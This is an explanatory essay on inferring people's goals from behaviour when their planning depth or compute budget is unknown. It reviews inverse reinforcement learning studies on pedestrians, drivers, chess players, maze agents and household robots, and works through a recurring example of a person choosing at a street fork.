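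For pedestrians, a single depth of five steps accounts for 6.1 of the 9.8 points gained over the standard method. For drivers, a single depth of 12 steps accounts for only 2.5 of the 8.9 points, and part of that may not come from depth, because the new method also leaves out a reward-shaping term that the standard one includes. Removing this term alone raised the standard method's accuracy for drivers to 0.644, one point below the single-depth planner. Kim and colleagues also took that planner from the set of four they had trained together, so it isn't an independent test of a single depth.

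Some of the remaining gain comes from averaging. In one training run for the drivers, the single-depth planner had an accuracy of 0.651. Giving all four planners equal weight in every situation raised it to 0.688, and letting the weights change with the situation raised it to 0.720. The equal-weight average doesn't depend on any assumption about when people look further ahead. Averaging several models often improves predictions because their errors partly cancel.

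None of these reward-based models predicted drivers especially well. The drivers did nothing on 79.4 per cent of the time steps, so always guessing "nothing" would have been more accurate than any of the models. Ignoring the road and giving each action its overall frequency as its probability would have produced a log loss of about 0.77, roughly half that of the best reward-based model. For pedestrians, the same method would have produced a loss of at most 1.27. The best reward-based model had a loss of 1.58, barely better than the 1.61 from giving all five actions equal probability.

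The standard method's loss of 15.67 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in six million for the pedestrians' actions, which is so low that it suggests a problem with training. A reasonable model of noisy planning would rarely assign such low probabilities to the actions of people who plan a few steps ahead. More likely, training made the planner's predictions far too confident. The shorter planners made less extreme predictions, which would lower their loss even if people planned far ahead.

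Overfitting does not explain the standard method's failure. In one training run, its loss for pedestrians was 14.2 on the training episodes and 15.3 on new ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mixture, which is more flexible, overfitted more but still predicted better. Its accuracy fell from 0.708 on the training episodes to 0.650 on new ones, while the standard method's fell from 0.570 to 0.544.

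Some evidence suggests that the standard planner was too good at the task. Pedestrians succeeded in 52 per cent of the new episodes. When the researchers had the models play, the standard planner succeeded about 79 per cent of the time, the single-depth model 62 per cent and the mixture 60 per cent. Limited foresight could explain why people did worse than the standard planner, but so could slow reactions or misjudged speeds.

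For the drivers, by contrast, planners that looked further ahead produced outcomes closer to people's. People crashed in 72 per cent of all their episodes. On new traffic scenarios, planners that looked 24 steps ahead crashed about 78 per cent of the time, and those that looked 12 steps ahead about 87 per cent. The planner with the shortest horizon, however, predicted individual actions best in training.

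A better fit at one horizon may partly reflect how well the planner estimates the value beyond that horizon. Even careful baselines therefore cannot fully separate the person's foresight from the difficulty of training the planner.

Changing the planner had a fairly small effect on the inferred reward. The rewards from the standard method and the mixture correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. When Kim and colleagues retrained the mixture with a different random seed, the rewards from the two runs correlated at about 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers. So for drivers, changing the assumption about foresight changed the reward hardly more than retraining did.

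This limits how far the argument about hidden assumptions applies, since two planners that predict very different behaviour can still lead to similar learned rewards. But the similarity may have other causes. Both methods gave their planners a fixed penalty for collisions, and in the pedestrian task also a bonus for success, so neither had to infer the whole goal from behaviour. Two highly correlated rewards can also differ in ways that matter, because they may score most actions similarly and still make different routes optimal. Kim and colleagues do not treat the learned reward as the person's true reward.

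### Planning depth when the rewards are known

Laboratory tasks avoid part of this problem because the experimenter sets the rewards and tells people what they are. If a short-sighted model predicts people better in these tasks, an unknown goal cannot explain the difference. Kim and colleagues base their assumption of limited foresight on several such studies.

In *Bonsai trees in your head* (2012), Huys, Eshel and colleagues asked people to plan sequences of moves that brought gains and losses. Models that cut the search short explained people's choices better than a model that considered every sequence to the end. People tended to stop thinking about a sequence when they reached a large loss, even when a larger gain came after it.

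Someone who stops planning at large losses but continues past small ones has no fixed planning horizon. Suppose one path begins with a loss of 70 and then brings a gain of 140, while another brings a single loss of 20. This person takes the second path, although the first would leave them 90 better off. An observer using a two-step planner would conclude that they value the gain at less than 50. A one-step planner would predict this choice correctly, but it would wrongly predict that the same person would refuse a small loss that leads to a large gain.

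Kim and colleagues report that in a study by Keramati and colleagues (2016), a weighted combination of planners with different depths fitted people's choices in a three-stage task better than any one of those planners did. Together with the effect of time pressure mentioned earlier, this suggests that a planner with one fixed horizon would mispredict the same person at some times.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. Its model searches through promising moves and uses a rough rule to judge the positions where the search stops. When the researchers fitted the model to people's moves, they found that more skilled players searched more deeply. They also tested it against response times and eye movements, which gives more reason to believe that it describes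 how people think and isn't just flexible enough to fit their choices.

These studies give reason to expect that a planner with limited depth will predict real people well. They also suggest that such a planner should roughly estimate the value of what lies beyond its search, ignore unpromising options, and search to a depth that varies with the person and the situation. A planner that always stops at the same depth and gives no value to anything further away does none of these things.

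### Shallow chess engines and weaker players

A planner that uses less computation can still fail as a model of people, as in chess. Programmers often weaken a chess engine by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. Such an engine can play differently from weaker human players, even though they probably also see less far ahead than stronger ones.

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* by limiting the chess engine Stockfish to different search depths and comparing its moves with those of online players of different strengths. Even shallow versions tended to match strong players better than weak ones, and the engine matched at most about four in ten human moves. The researchers also trained neural networks, called Maia, each on games by players within a narrow range of skill. These networks chose moves without search, matched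 up to about half of the human moves, and were most accurate for players close to the level they were trained on.

A shallow chess engine and a weak player make different mistakes. Within its depth limit, the engine examines every reply it cannot safely rule out, so it rarely misses a simple capture. A person may follow one attack for several moves and overlook a piece that the opponent can take immediately. Reducing the engine's depth makes it play worse but doesn't reproduce this uneven attention, so someone who used the engine to infer a player's aims might mistake an oversight for a deliberate sacrifice.

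Later work suggests that search can help predict people's moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added search to a network that imitated human players, and penalised the search for straying too far from the network's choices. In chess and Go, this predicted people's moves better than the network alone and also played better. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas later inferred search budgets from chess players' moves. More computation improved the predictions when a model of human play guided the search, which suggests that accuracy depends on which moves the search examines as well as how far ahead it looks.

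## Inferring the person's planning limits along with their goals

Studies of games suggest that people differ in how much they search before they move. A modeller can therefore estimate the limit on a person's planning from behaviour, along with their goals, instead of letting the code's time limit determine it. Shah and colleagues let a neural network learn the whole planner. A more modest approach keeps a standard search algorithm and estimates only how long the person runs it.

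### A distribution over stopping times

Jacob and colleagues call their version a latent inference budget model, where "latent" means that nobody observes the budget directly. In this model, a person draws a budget β before each action, plans until it runs out and acts on the result. The probability of an action is an average over the possible budgets:

P(a | s, R) = Σ P(β) × P(a | s, R, β).

The program searches for the reward function R and the distribution P(β) that together make the recorded actions most probable. It can fit a separate distribution for each person or group, with one reward function shared by all of them.

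Suppose a person at the fork values the meal at 5 and looks four steps ahead half the time and two steps ahead the other half. They turn left with probability 0.05 when they look four steps ahead and 0.88 when they look two, or 0.46 overall. An observer who assumed that they always look four steps ahead would infer that they value the meal at about 2.14, barely more than the snack. The budget model includes the true explanation, but choices at this fork can't distinguish it from the observer's, because both predict a left turn 46 per cent of the time.

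Considering many budgets need not take much longer than considering one, because the method uses anytime algorithms, which still give an answer if stopped early. Breadth-first search, for example, examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on, so a search to depth 20 also produces the answers for depths 1 to 19.

The modeller still has to choose the largest budget to consider. If limited computing power keeps it to three steps, every budget predicts that the person at the fork turns left 88 per cent of the time, whatever the meal is worth. The computing limit has then again become an assumption about people, because the model cannot represent a far-sighted person who loves the meal.

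### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps, and the program had to infer how far each one searched and the reward for each exit. The agents estimated the value of the position where their search stopped with a heuristic, a rule of thumb based on the distance to each exit and its reward.

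They then applied the model to two sets of human data. In a colour game, a speaker describes one of three colour patches so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker who thinks about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purple. In chess, the budget is the number of positions a tree search examines before the player moves.

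The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The programs predicted the agent's next step in the mazes, the speaker's intended colour in the colour game and the player's next move in chess. For the human data, the last two rows come from models that grouped people by skill.

| Model | Mazes | Colours | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5 | 83.3 | 42.1 |
| One fixed budget | 16 | 83.0 | 43.6 |
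| Inferred noise or search setting | 20 | 83.9 | 43.8 |
| Inferred distribution of budgets | 44 | 84.0 | 44.2 |

The fixed budget was a depth of 20 in the mazes, one round of reasoning in the colour game and 100 positions in chess. The third row shows results for a Boltzmann model in the mazes and the colour game, and in chess for a model that adjusts how closely the search follows a network that imitates human play.

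The large gain in the mazes came under ideal conditions, because Jacob and colleagues generated the data from the same model they fitted. They gave the program the agents' search algorithm and the form of their heuristic. The alternatives were also weak, since guessing among four directions would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

The program recovered the agents' search depths almost perfectly, but the study doesn't report how close the inferred exit rewards were to the true ones. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from mistakes in the inferred rewards. If so, the program was better at inferring limits than goals. But the agents' choices were partly random, so even a program with the correct rewards would have made some prediction errors.

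The gains on human data were much smaller. When the researchers grouped the colour games by difficulty instead of skill, the budget model got 82.7 per cent right, slightly less than a model that did not reason about the other player.

The inferred budgets provide better evidence. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. In the colour game, the weakest of six groups seemed to use words literally, while stronger groups sometimes reasoned about the listener. These patterns would be surprising if the budgets were unrelated to how much people think.

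However, neither human test required the program to separate an unknown goal from an unknown limit. The chess players all presumably wanted to win, and the researchers estimated the value of positions before fitting the budgets. In the colour game, the training data included the colour each speaker meant.

### Goals behind failed plans

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled people who plan part of the way, act and then plan again. Each time, the person explores a random number of states, which averages 38 with the study's settings. They tend to explore states with a low value of

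f = c + h,

where c is the cost of getting there and h is a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. This estimate gives the person a sense of direction even when the goal is too far away to plan for in full.

In one of the study's mazes, the blue gem is behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck. An exact planner would never open that door to get the blue gem, so an observer who assumed exact planning might take the move as evidence of a different goal. The program models the agent as a limited planner, which can waste its key this way, and correctly infers that the agent wants the blue gem.

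Eight people watched ten paths through such mazes, including six that were inefficient or failed, and judged what the agent wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the program's and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann-rational model. This shows that the program's judgements are similar to people's, although people can also misjudge each other's goals.

In a more direct test, five people completed 30 tasks each in the mazes and in a game of spelling words with blocks. Three quarters of the way through, the program's best guess was right 79 per cent of the time in the mazes, which had three possible goals, and 73 per cent in the block game, which had five.

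Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the distribution of budgets in advance rather than estimating it. In simulations, they kept the program's settings fixed and changed how the agents planned. When the agents explored an average of 8 states instead of 38, accuracy in the mazes fell from 73 to 53 per cent. When agents in the block game used a cruder heuristic, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent. Part of the loss came from the agents behaving more randomly, which would make their goals harder to infer with any model.

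A later study, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), explains that this kind of model also makes goals easier to infer. If the observer assumes that people do only limited planning at each step, the observer has to simulate only that much planning. Here the modeller openly states the shortcut as an assumption about people, but the time it saves is not evidence that the assumption is true.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applied a related idea to robots that learn household tasks from one to three demonstrations. A model trained on images and text proposes short programs that might describe the task, such as putting utensils in a pot in order of size. For each program, a planner then scores how sensible the demonstration would have been if that was what the person intended. The robot's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher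 after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than with methods that had no such scoring.

These gains show that planning can help a robot infer a person's goal, but they don't measure the person's planning limits. Zandonati and colleagues treat the planner's finite compute budget as one of several sources of randomness in its plans, and they don't estimate a separate budget for the person who gave the demonstration.

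### Unknown discounts and unfinished learning

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied experts who want the same things but discount the future differently. They developed two algorithms that estimate a shared reward function and a discount factor for each expert. They also pointed out that more reward functions fit the behaviour when the discount factors are unknown.

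At the fork, a person with discount factor g who values the meal at m has log-odds of turning right of g⁴m − 2, so we can infer only the product g⁴m from their turns. A person with g = 0.5 who values the meal at 5 behaves like a patient person who values it at about 0.31. Observing a second person with the same tastes doesn't solve the problem, because that person's discount factor is also unknown.

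If the restaurant were two steps away instead, the observer could infer g²m from each person's turns. Dividing g⁴m by g²m gives g², from which the observer can calculate g and then m. The observer would get a separate estimate of m for each person, and if these disagreed, would know that the two people had different tastes or that the model of discounting was wrong.

People may also act against their own interests because they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who is still discovering which films they like. How much an observer can infer about their preferences depends on how they learn.

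One model assumes only that the person's average reward approaches what they would have got by always acting optimally. The observer can then learn which action is best, but generally not how much better it is than the others. Someone who always chooses thrillers might love them and dislike everything else, or might like all films equally.

In the other model, the person chooses noisily according to their current estimates, which improve over time. The observer can then infer from the person's mistakes how close the options are in value. In the simplest case, the observer can estimate these differences by taking the logarithm of how often the person chooses each option and dividing it by the noise coefficient, which must be known. If the person's total estimation error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the average error after 10,000 choices is a tenth of what it was after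 100.

This result doesn't cover a permanent planning limit. A person who looks only two steps ahead undervalues the right turn by 5 on every visit to the fork, so their estimates never improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture bounded rationality, and they leave more realistic models of learning to future work.

### Different planners and rewards behind the same behaviour

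A more basic objection to estimating goals and limits together comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, who prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The planner can simply ignore the reward and always return that policy.

Suppose a person turns left on every visit to the fork. They may prefer the snack and plan well, prefer the meal but always choose the worse option, or want nothing at all and turn left out of habit. All three explanations fit the behavior perfectly, and more visits would not rule any of them out.

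Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd, so simplicity alone can't identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. For example, given a program that describes the person's behaviour, a few more lines can define a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A planner that looks one step ahead then reproduces the behaviour. A realistic explanation has to be longer because it must also distinguish the person's mistakes from their wishes.

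This part of the argument is less formal than the first. It depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that gave any chosen explanation a very short description.

Observing people in more environments doesn't necessarily help. A person who wants meals and always takes the best option behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid meals and always takes the worst option, in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that behaviour alone cannot provide the assumptions an observer needs about the planner or the reward.

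The budget model includes such an assumption because it covers only people who search for good outcomes with a particular algorithm. This excludes people who ignore the goal or seek the worst outcome. The theorem therefore does not settle whether behaviour can determine the budget under this assumption.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, instead of choosing a planner. It keeps every reward function that respects all the limits, and observing more people can narrow this set.

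But this may leave a wide range of possible values. At the fork, a short-sighted person who values the meal at 5 loses 2.64 per visit on average. If the observer allows exactly that loss, the meal could be worth anything from about −20 to 5. The modeller must also choose the limit on this loss without knowing what the person wants.

### When the planning limit is known

Even a correct estimate of someone's planning limit may not reveal their goal. Skalse and Abate studied how much an observer who knows exactly how a person weighs future rewards could learn about that person's goal from unlimited data. Their results cover truncated horizons as well as discounting.

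They show that for any two people who weigh the future differently, there is some environment in which one person's behaviour is not enough to predict the other's, even if both have the same reward function. At the fork, for example, we can't tell from the turns of someone who looks two steps ahead what they would do with more foresight. An assistant that can see the whole street would need to know this to help them.

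A second theorem applies to nearly every environment that always ends within a fixed number of steps, provided the two people give different weight to the next step relative to the present. Someone who looks two steps ahead gives the next step full weight, while someone with a discount factor of 0.99 gives it 99 per cent, so the theorem covers this pair. It doesn't cover the two-step person and a far-sighted person who doesn't discount, because both give the next step full weight.

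The weights also don't determine how someone deals with their own changes of mind. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, joining a gym is worth −1, exercising is worth −16 and the later benefits are worth 30. The person divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. Before they join, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. After they join, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

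Skalse and Abate describe three people with these same preferences. One joins and sticks to the original plan. Another joins without expecting to change their mind, then goes home. The third foresees the change and never joins. An observer who estimated only the discounting would still have to decide which of the three they were watching. The study leaves open which type best describes humans.

### Moving the restaurant closer

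Changing the compute budget or the time step changes only the observer's planner, while changing the layout also changes the problem that the person has to solve. Suppose the restaurant at the fork moves from four steps away to two, which puts it within range of someone who looks only two steps ahead. The table shows how often each kind of person turns right if their foresight and their taste for the meal stay the same.

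| Person | Restaurant four steps away | Restaurant two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, values the meal at 5 | 95% | 95% |
| Short-sighted, values the meal at 5 | 12% | 95% |
| Far-sighted, values the meal at 1 | 27% | 27% |
| Short-sighted, values the meal at 1 | 12% | 27% |

When the restaurant is four steps away, the two short-sighted people behave identically. When it is two steps away, the one who loves the meal turns right 95 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent.

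Suppose the observer starts by giving each kind of person a probability of 0.25. After a left turn with the distant restaurant, the probability that the meal is worth 5 falls to 0.37. An observer who was certain that the person was far-sighted would have put it at 0.06. After a right turn with the nearby restaurant, the first observer's probability rises to 0.67. If the person repeats both choices twice, the observer can be 97 per cent sure that they are short-sighted and love the meal. Seeing only more visits to the distant restaurant could show that the person was short-sighted, but would leave the probability that the meal is worth 5 at 0.5.

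Moving the restaurant also shortens the walk, which allows another explanation. A far-sighted person who values the meal at 10 and each step at −2.5 would get 0 from the distant restaurant and 5 from the nearby one. They would turn right 12 per cent of the time when the restaurant is distant and 95 per cent when it is nearby, exactly like the short-sighted person who loves the meal.

We could distinguish the two people by observing their choices at a third distance. If the restaurant were three steps away, the person who dislikes walking would turn right 62 per cent of the time, while the short-sighted person would still turn right only 12 per cent.

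It is better to change how hard the meal is to find while keeping the walk the same length. The two mazes in Jacob and colleagues' example of the orange and blue stars differ in this way. If each star has a fixed reward, no optimal planner can explain the person's choices in both mazes, but a planner with a limited search can. An assistant could then give the person a hint about the route instead of concluding that they preferred the blue star.

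### What the modeller still has to assume

These comparisons still depend on a particular search algorithm. Budgets from different algorithms aren't interchangeable. For example, a depth of five steps in a maze has no equivalent in a model that counts the states a person explores. No single depth in a breadth-first model describes someone who follows one promising route for ten steps and ignores the others.

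A mistake about the heuristic can look like a planning limit. Suppose a person looks two steps ahead and guesses that the rest of the street is worth half as much as the best meal it might offer. If they value the meal at 5, they turn right 62 per cent of the time when the restaurant is distant and 95 per cent when it is nearby. A budget model without this heuristic would fit these choices by assuming the person looks all the way to the distant restaurant about 60 per cent of the time.

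Here the observer gets the goal right but the planning limit wrong. The error matters on a similar street with no restaurant at the end. The person might make the same guess and still turn right 62 per cent of the time, while the model would predict 12 per cent. An observer who trusted the model might conclude that the person liked the street itself.

The limit must also stay the same while the layout changes, or change in a way the modeller can predict. The chess results suggest that people search more when they have more time or a stronger opponent. If a person at the fork looked further ahead when hungry, the observer could not attribute every change in their behaviour to the restaurant's position.

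One way to reduce the number of unknowns is to measure someone's foresight in a task with known rewards, then use the result to infer their goals in another task. This works only if the measure carries over between tasks, and so far there is little evidence that it does. Kim and colleagues studied pedestrians and drivers, and measured how much each person's inferred planning depth changed near a vehicle. Depth increased more for more impulsive drivers, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their scores in the task. For pedestrians, the correlation was −0.25 and could easily have arisen by chance.

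The opposite signs don't necessarily conflict, because drivers tended to look further ahead near a vehicle, while pedestrians tended to look less far ahead. In both tasks, more impulsive people seemed to change their planning depth more, in the usual direction for that task. But different people took part in the two tasks, so the study doesn't show whether a person's depth in one task carries over to the other. The measure was also unstable for drivers. When the researchers retrained the program on the same data, agreement between the runs was only 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect.
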